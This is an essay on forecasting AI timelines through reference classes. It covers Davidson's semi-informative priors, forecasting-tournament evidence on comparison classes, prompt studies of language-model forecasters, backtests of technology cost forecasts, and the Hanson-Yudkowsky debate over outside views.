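|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
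| When counting starts | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

A rough check of the central figure gives 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%. Davidson's full calculation gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%, a forecast that looks low as of late 2026.

Davidson calls both ends of the 1% to 18% range, which is not a statistical interval, quite extreme, because the low end combines several cautious assumptions and the high end several bold ones. He also warns that the model's forecasts for the first few years are too high, since it does not account for how far the AI of 2020 was from AGI. Assuming that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2025 lowers the 8% forecast for 2036 to 4.6%.

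### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that research is not like a series of coin tosses with a fixed chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. In an online discussion of the *Grokking* guide, one commenter called the approach "useless" and argued that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense here.

Davidson gives three replies, and discusses the objection further in his response to Hájek and Strasser. First, a forecaster can start counting later, for example in 1966, to skip the years when success was impossible. Second, a forecaster can model AGI as several separate tasks that researchers must all complete, which makes early success very unlikely. When Davidson modeled it this way and kept the chance of success within the first 100 years at 25%, the result for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with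 100. Third, he argues that the result depends much more on the inputs than on the shape of the curve, and that another reasonable curve would change it by less than a factor of two. He concedes that this last argument is not conclusive.

The second reply depends on the forecaster not knowing how many tasks remain. Under Laplace's original rule, one task known to be unsolved after 64 years gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but three independent ones give only 0.8%. Davidson left out the number of remaining tasks because estimating it requires a judgment about the state of AI.

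Another academic reviewer objected to reducing everything to a single probability, because this discards information about the forecaster's confidence. The reviewer preferred to keep several probabilities, weight each one, and choose the action with the smallest possible regret after taking the weights into account. Davidson illustrated the difference with a decision about whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, one predicts that AGI is near and four that it is far.

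- **Expected value:** investing is worth 3/5 on average and not investing is worth 1, so one should not invest.
- **Regret:** investing could turn out to be worse than the alternative by 1, and not investing could turn out to be worse by 2, so one should invest.

Davidson accepted a reviewer's point that pooling the models suits only people who want to maximize expected value. He said he had started with the simplest version, and that comparing decision rules would have required a much more ambitious report. The reviewer also suspected that ten smart people would think of many more relevant factors, and Davidson agreed that his result was only one perspective.

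The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them throughout the text. Davidson does collect the main inputs in a table, and an online calculator lets readers replace them with their own.

Reviewers also suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson says in his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, that he tried to include some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This is fairer than choosing only one kind, but the result tends toward the middle of whatever range he considered, as it would if two opponents nominated equal numbers of cases. A class of ancient ambitions could have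 extended that range downward.

Davidson may also have counted the failures before 2020 twice. He preferred starting chances below 1/100 partly because higher ones make AGI look impossible after 64 years of failure. But the model already lowers the forecast to account for those failures. The starting chance should reflect only what a person could have believed in 1956, and Davidson has acknowledged that knowing about the failures may have made his range too low.

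## What forecasting tournaments show about comparison classes

Davidson's forecast for 2036 will take years to score. A forecasting tournament gives faster results because the organizers ask many people about events in the coming months and score the answers as the outcomes become known. Researchers have used tournaments to test whether people who think in comparison classes forecast better.

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, posed 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the project with thousands of online volunteers. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*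 (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project called the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, which luck alone can't explain.

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) illustrate comparison classes with the US assessment, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq almost certainly had weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the world's 194 countries had or were thought to have nuclear weapons (4%), and 26 had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (13%). In the Middle East, the share was 3 in 18 (17%). These rates differ by a factor of four, but all are far from certainty, and Chang and colleagues argue that this should have made the analysts hesitate. However, Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. A class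 limited to countries with such a history would probably have given a much higher rate, making the wrong answer look more likely.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. The course had two versions in the first year. Probability training began with comparison classes and base rates, then covered historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and common biases. Scenario training taught people to question their assumptions, look for causes and imagine best and worst cases. The project merged the two versions in the second year and added lessons on politics in the third.

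The scores below use Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 to 2, twice the usual range for yes-or-no questions.

| Year | Training | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.38 (119 people) | 0.42 (152 people) | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 0.38 (113 people) | 0.42 (the same 152) | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.34 (205 people) | 0.39 (194 people) | 12% |
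| 3 | Combined, with politics | 0.32 (97 people) | 0.34 (116 people) | 6% |
| 4 | Combined, with politics | 0.35 (102 people) | 0.38 (131 people) | 7% |

This is a good result for an hour's work, but it does not isolate the effect of comparison classes. In the only year when the project compared the two versions, scenario training worked just as well without comparison classes.

Part of the gain came from the extra effort of updating forecasts more often. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained forecasters. Chang and colleagues' estimates imply that the extra updating explains roughly a fifth of the gain in the first and third years.

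Dropouts may also have made the training look more effective than it was. The analysis includes only people who answered more than 30 questions. If the first-year groups started out equal in size, more of the trained forecasters answered too few questions to be included, and those who remained may have been unusually motivated. But in the second year the groups were almost the same size and the gain was the largest of any year, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

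### What forecasters said they had used

In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could check boxes for the principles they had used. Chang and colleagues then compared the scores, which are adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Lower scores are better.

| Principle marked | Explanations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
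| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| At least one principle | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| No principle | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters (no boxes offered) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Of the ten principles, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use them, which can make the association misleading. For example, the poor score in the post-mortem row probably reflects an earlier mistake, since Chang and colleagues point out that people usually conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast. Similarly, people may cite comparison classes when they have good data, or because they are generally careful forecasters. The analysis also treats the 580 explanations as independent, although one person could have written many of them.

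Comparison classes were also too rare to explain most of the benefit of training. Trained forecasters checked the box for them in only 9% of their explanations. The average score for all trained explanations was about 0.40. Without the 580 that had the box checked, it would have been 0.43, still well below the untrained forecasters' 0.49. By this measure, comparison classes account for about a quarter of the gap. The true share could be larger if forecasters often used them without checking the box.

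A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought reference classes were perhaps the most important part of the training. Tetlock advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting it using the inside view. Kokotajlo also cites a smaller tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, in which simple extrapolations of past trends beat the experts. He considers this strong evidence for the outside view, but this uses the term more loosely, because extending one country's trend does not require a set of similar countries.

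### Comparison classes in written explanations

People often misreport how they reasoned. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, therefore looked for comparison classes in what forecasters had written. In 2019, for example, IARPA asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's behavior when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The researchers counted the second rationale as using a comparison class.

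Researchers trained a computer model on 200 labeled explanations, half of which used a comparison class. The model then scored each new explanation from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to use one, based on words such as "last", "average" and "between". To check the model, one of the researchers rated more than 300 other explanations without seeing its scores. The researcher's ratings and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.52, so the model was useful but made many mistakes.

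In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between forecasters' average comparison-class score and their accuracy was 0.32. It was 0.18 in the 2019 tournament, whose forecasters came from an online marketplace for small jobs. Comparison-class language therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy in the first tournament and 3% in the second. In 2019, weighing opposing views predicted accuracy slightly better, with a correlation of 0.20.

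In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, accuracy correlated at 0.33 with the text scores but at only 0.15 with the forecasters' own check marks. The two measures correlated at just 0.29 with each other, so at least one of them is a poor guide to whether people used comparison classes.

Diligence could explain some of these results. Longer explanations tended to get higher comparison-class scores, and forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate. Comparison-class language predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, but diligent forecasters may look up more history and also do everything else more carefully.

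Training had little effect on the language. Among explanations of equal length, it raised the score by 0.02. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that an untrained person working alone who wrote 50 words would score about 0.22, and a trained one 0.24. Training also led people to write about 16 more words, which brings the trained person's score to nearly 0.26. The researchers call this a "strong increase" in their discussion, but it seems small by their own estimates.

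Another experiment in the fourth year came closer to testing the use of comparison classes itself. The project judged some trained forecasters on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines rather than on their accuracy. This raised their comparison-class scores by about 0.02, as much as training had, but they were no more accurate than other trained forecasters. On an accuracy scale where higher is better, they averaged 0.00 when working alone, compared with 0.01 for the others, and 0.18 in teams, compared with 0.21. A regression covering all four years does estimate that judging forecasters this way improved accuracy by 0.04, less than half the gain from training. People who know that someone will check for comparison classes can mention them without forecasting much better.

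### Instructions to language models

Researchers can instruct a language model to use base rates while keeping everything else the same. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts, including one that only asked for a probability. They gave each prompt to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024. The table shows how five of the prompts changed the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

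| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Estimate rates for several reference classes and weight them | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Consider one similar past event | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | +0.025 |

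The models' average score was about 0.22, so an improvement of 0.011 is about 5%, close to what training achieved with people in its weakest year. But in the main analysis, neither of the first two instructions had a significant effect. A change of at least 0.011 in either direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so with 37 useless instructions we would expect one or two such changes. Both instructions did have a significant effect in the simpler analysis, which was also preregistered, but that analysis is less reliable because it ignores that all the prompts share the same questions and models.

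Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining instructions did not increase the benefit. Using both base-rate instructions improved the score by only 0.004, and asking the models to start from a base rate and reason step by step made no difference.

The instruction to weight several classes resembles Muehlhauser's proposal for ending reference class tennis. It is a weak test of that proposal because the models had to list the classes, recall the rates and choose the weights in a single answer, without a search tool to check them.

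The Bayesian instruction also told the models to begin with historical data or general knowledge, so the starting point probably didn't cause the harm. The models then had to revise their estimate for each new piece of information. Their answers were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian reasoning without being able to do it properly.

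All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They prompted the models to "set the outside view first" and start from the base rate of the relevant reference class, and gave them the formula for turning a past rate into a probability. For example, three events in 20 years imply a 7% chance of another within six months.

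Every model received the advice about base rates in every version of the test, so the results cannot show whether the advice helped. All 12 models scored better when they could search dated news articles and run calculations. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 to 0.554 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Market prices still scored better, at 0.498.

Training a model on outcomes can also have a much larger effect than rewording its instructions. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for accurate probabilities, which lowered its score on the Forecast-Dojo questions from 0.731 to 0.626, a 14% improvement. The reward did not depend on whether the model used base rates, so this improvement is not evidence that base rates help.

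### Untested choices, long horizons and rare events

None of these studies compared ways of building a reference class. A forecaster who counted every missile launch in a complete database could check the same box as one who remembered two launches from the news. Researchers could test whether the complete list helps by giving randomly chosen groups different lists for the same question and comparing their scores. They could test narrow classes against broad ones in the same way.

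Some tournament questions also make it unusually easy to choose a comparison class. In 2019, IARPA asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more would strike anywhere in the world within about five months. Seismologists keep long records of such earthquakes, and forecasters have little reason to argue about which class to use. A new technology rarely has such an obvious class.

Most questions in the 2011 to 2015 tournament concerned events between a month and a year away, and the Forecast-Dojo test events all opened and closed within three months. Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so five, ten or twenty years ahead. He concludes that the tournament evidence does not directly show whether reference classes work for questions about advanced AI. He still recommends using the outside view more than comes naturally, because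 forecasters who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill.

The tournaments provide even less evidence about very rare events. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Karvetski and colleagues also dropped forecasts from the 2019 data when the crowd's forecast was within about five percentage points of the right answer, to remove questions that were nearly settled. Because this rule selects on the outcome, forecasts about an event to which the crowd gave a 3% chance stayed in the data only if the event happened. If a forecaster sensibly gave it 1%, that forecast could hurt their score but not improve it. Ye and colleagues used a similar filter for Forecast-Dojo, dropping events when the market had given the eventual outcome an average probability above about 95%.

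Even without such filters, the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, their average scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect, though the tenfold difference between their forecasts would matter greatly to an insurer or a regulator. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 disasters will happen, and the forecaster who said 0.1% will then get the better score.

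## What past technology forecasts show

Tournaments mostly score forecasts about the next few months. People have also published forecasts about technology decades ahead, and many of those dates have passed. A forecaster can use these old predictions as a reference class for new ones by checking what share came true. Published estimates of that share range from 7% to about 80%, depending on who collected the predictions and how they scored them.

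### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list makes a good sampling frame because they finished it before anyone knew the outcomes. Albright (2002) scored all 100 predictions in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges from science and industry rated each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear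 explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share of the predictions to come true, though he says they may have meant something weaker. If they gave each prediction a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every prediction 50%.

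The 45% figure is uncertain because the judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived. They disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

Albright also sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Someone judging a new prediction about computing therefore has to choose between a base rate of 45% from the broader class and 80% from the narrower one. Albright gives a reason to prefer the narrower class. Computing costs had been falling steadily for decades, and each fall made further innovation cheaper. But he already knew the results when he offered this explanation. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes an older collection by George Wise (1976) with an equally wide spread, from 18% right for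 housing technology to 78% in the best of 18 areas.

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of field. The futurist Ray Kurzweil rated 78% of a set of his own predictions as entirely correct. The blogger Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions and put their accuracy at 7%.

These hit rates reflect false alarms but not the innovations that forecasters failed to predict, because the rates cover only the predictions that forecasters made.

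### Accuracy by method and horizon

Researchers at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, built a larger collection of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine traits of a forecast and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The study also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round covered 310 verified forecasts. An extension in 2012 drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them.

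Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents that the foundation had chosen for rigor and relevance, most of them published in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. She registered the study in advance. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

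By this rule, 152 (35%) of the 435 forecasts she could verify were successes. The table shows the five methods with more than ten forecasts.

| Method | Successes | Rate | Forecasts from the largest single document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 40 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 37 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 49 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 76 |
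| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 60 |

The last column gives reason to doubt that the method explains the difference. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study, which asked about topics such as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations report on the growth of cities. Experts might have done much better on urban population, and trend lines would have been little help with high-IQ machines. Success rates also differed widely between documents that used the same method. A quantitative NASA report on space had a success rate of 68%, while one by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had a rate of 20%.

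Mullins found that the success rate did not decline with longer horizons. It was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But her rule for counting a success allows a wider margin of error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast succeeds if the event happens within a six-year window, while a forecast made in 1964 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens from 1989 to 2010.

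She also reports that every method beat random guessing, for which she calculated a success rate of 21%. But her test could only detect methods that were worse than guessing, and when it didn't find that a method was worse, she concluded that it was better. The expert forecasts had a success rate of 17% after she removed outliers, which is below the 21% benchmark. If one accepts the benchmark, the other four methods in the table beat it by more than chance would explain, but Muehlhauser does not find it convincing. It assumes a guesser who picks a date at random, but some forecasts needed no date, such as one that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000.

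Her conclusion that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late has a different problem. She could measure the error in years only for events that had happened, which accounted for 236 of the 423 forecasts left after she removed outliers. An event predicted for 1990 that still hadn't happened in 2018 was at least 28 years late, but her calculation excludes it. This is the same mistake as estimating how long conjectures stay open from only the solved ones.

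In the follow-up, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at all, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. This does not support Fye and colleagues' earlier suggestion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. They had also suggested that quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

### Records too vague or incomplete to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that very little can be learned from the old exercises. The first of seven reasons is vague wording. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked because nobody said what counts as reliable, unlike a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

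Some precise forecasts are also hard to check because the records have gaps. Mullins rejected only eight of the 769 forecasts as unusable, but did not verify another 326, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information. Counting all 326 as failures would lower the overall success rate from 35% to 20%, while counting them all as successes would raise it to 63%. Even among the forecasts she did verify, 41% required at least moderate interpretation. For example, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the prediction.

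Muehlhauser's other objections would remain even with perfect records. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a 35% success rate could mean that they were grossly overconfident or that they sensibly considered their predictions unlikely to come true. They had little incentive to be accurate, since usually nobody planned to check. Researchers usually have no simple forecast of the same events to compare with the original forecasts, and no experiment to show why one method did better. Questions from the 1960s may also have little in common with the ones a foundation asks now.

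### Forecasting from every past year

Farmer and Lafond avoided most of these problems by making the forecasts themselves. They backtested a fixed formula on the cost histories of their 53 technologies, using every possible starting year and horizon. Since the formula produced every forecast, the results did not depend on which forecasts people chose to remember.

The model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost. If *y*ₜ is the log of the cost in year *t*, then

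*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the price by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. A trend line fitted through the data would instead assume that the price will soon return to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extends it from the latest cost. The expected squared error in the log is

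*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having estimated the trend from only *m* years, and this mistake grows with every year of the forecast. For a technology with *K* = 0.15, about the value for solar panels, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 33 years |
|---|---|---|
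| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.5 | Factor of 2.3 |

The actual errors grew with horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to momentum, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. Over long horizons, this multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The best match to the errors was θ = 0.63, which gives a factor of 1.9.

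Their worked example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The expected change in the log is 17 × (−0.10) = −1.7, so the median forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15.
2. With 33 years of data, τ + τ²/*m* is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8. The full correction for momentum raises this to 47.4.
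3. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03, so the 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.13.
4. The 2013 price is 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the median, which leaves about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Without the correction for momentum, that chance would be 1.3%.

Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. DNA sequencing costs fell so fast that the trend implies a drop of more than 4,000-fold over ten years, but forecasts that far ahead are typically off by a factor of about 35, even before the correction.

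### Which technologies were in the test

The test used 8,212 forecasts, each based on the previous five years of cost changes. These forecasts are far from independent, and Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same procedure on simulated data. Longer series also produce many more forecasts. By Farmer and Lafond's counting formula, the longest series, 79 years of US milk prices, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212, or a third. The main results use only forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and milk supplies a fifth of those. They report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

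Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Farmer and Lafond started with 66, then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This selects on the outcome, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would keep improving. They got similar results from random halves of the 53, but that check can't show how including the other 13 would have changed the errors.

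The formula is therefore a better guide to a technology with an established record of falling costs than to a new one. Even for the 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to the total amount produced rather than to time.

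### Experts against trend models

Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They blame vested interests and herding for some of the bias in expert forecasts, but nuclear power is only one technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies. They collected probability forecasts that experts had given in earlier years, generated forecasts from the same period with four models based on time or production, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

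The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying given how often their earlier ranges had missed the actual costs.

But nearly all the expert and model forecasts were too pessimistic about progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the forecast errors for the six technologies share a cause and provide less evidence than six independent tests would. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at long horizons, where their mostly chemical technologies improved more slowly than forecast. If an analyst used only one of these collections to correct a new forecast, the choice of collection would determine whether they adjusted it toward faster or slower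 progress.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* forecasts the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (which use electricity to make hydrogen), using methods backtested on more than 50 technologies. These forecasts depend on how much of each technology people install, so a forecast of low costs may come true only if governments and companies act on it.

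### Ninety-five predictions about AI

The best-known collection of AI forecasts shows how a set's makeup can shape the lesson people draw from it. In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a larger database of published statements that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gathered. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, and that old predictions that had already failed looked like current ones. Many readers concluded that AI experts have nothing useful to say about dates.

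AI Impacts later reported that the comparison with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached their prediction, for example by appealing to expert authority.

The database also includes only statements that people chose to publish. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200. AI Impacts compared the database with surveys, which include people who would never have volunteered a date, and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

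The failed predictions have a further bias. In 2012, human-level AI did not exist, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be wrong. The same is true of any event that people are still waiting for, whether it is one year away or a thousand. The failures show that those forecasters were too early, but they are little evidence about forecasters who named later dates. Since 2022, forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast.

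### From costs to harms

Technology costs suit backtesting because companies and governments record them every year, in the same units, whether or not anything dramatic happens. Farmer and Lafond's method produces 406 overlapping forecasts from a 34-year record. A forecast that a technology will cause a disaster within 30 years gives one result after 30 years, and most such forecasts state no probability.

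Researchers have seldom scored forecasts of harm. Mullins sorted the forecasts in her study into six domains, including technology, energy and the environment, but none for accidents. She could verify only three forecasts from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), one of the century's most famous warnings. Tetlock's older tournament is a partial exception because it included questions about nuclear proliferation up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock and several colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists beat generalists on those questions, but not on whether countries' borders would change.

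Harm forecasts are also harder to score fairly, because people may act on them, as governments did on the warnings about CFCs. John Vanston, chairman of the consulting firm Technology Futures, writes that the best forecasts often fail to come true for this reason.

Cost trends can still supply the exposure part of a risk estimate. If a danger grows as DNA sequencing or synthesis becomes cheaper, a forecaster can use past costs to estimate, with a stated range of error, how many people will be able to afford the technology in ten years. The forecaster still needs the rate of harm per user, and has to take it from accident records as incomplete as those for laboratory infections.

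## The dispute over outside views in AI forecasting

Cost trends and accident records from other technologies can inform an AI forecast only if AI resembles those technologies. Forecasters have disagreed about this since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument on the blog they shared.

### Hanson's growth transitions

Hanson thought people trust detailed stories about the future too much. He therefore set aside how AI might work and looked for earlier events that had permanently raised the rate of growth. He found four, beginning with the first animal brains. Yudkowsky lists Hanson's data in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a 2010 post criticizing the method. The last column below shows each doubling time divided by the next one.

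| Period | Began | Doubling time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148-fold |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267-fold |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now 15 | 57-fold |

If the next speedup fell within the range of these three, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's post "Outside View of Singularity" (2008) gave a similar estimate of a week to a month. He added that the transition would take a few years at most and was perhaps overdue. By the dates in the table, brains went through about 16 doublings before humans appeared, hunters through nine before farming, and farmers through seven or eight before industry.

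The series changes what it measures, from brain size to population to economic output. Its division into steps is also open to question. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes output doubling about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, then speeding up to a new steady rate. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that also relies on estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, lists successive doublings since the year 0 as taking about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. On this reading, growth followed one long curve, accelerating over several centuries until around 1975, so a forecaster has no separate transitions to count.

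### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change than a faster economy. He thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from obscurity to overwhelming power in a short time, which he and Hanson called "foom". According to Kaj Sotala's summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of their posts, Hanson put the odds that a single AI would make this leap suddenly and without warning below 1%, while Yudkowsky put them above 10%.

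Yudkowsky accepted the psychological research behind the outside view but thought Hanson had applied the method too broadly. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Past essays are a good guide because they resemble the next essay as closely as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky saw no such resemblance between farming and a machine that redesigns itself.

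He made the point with a parody in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). His version of Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. When a skeptic answers that death is not much like sleep, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a manager who insists that his late project is different from all the others. The skeptic replies that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without an earlier landing to guide them because they understood the parts. For something both unfamiliar and poorly understood, he would draw only tentative conclusions, and only when the evidence was lopsided.

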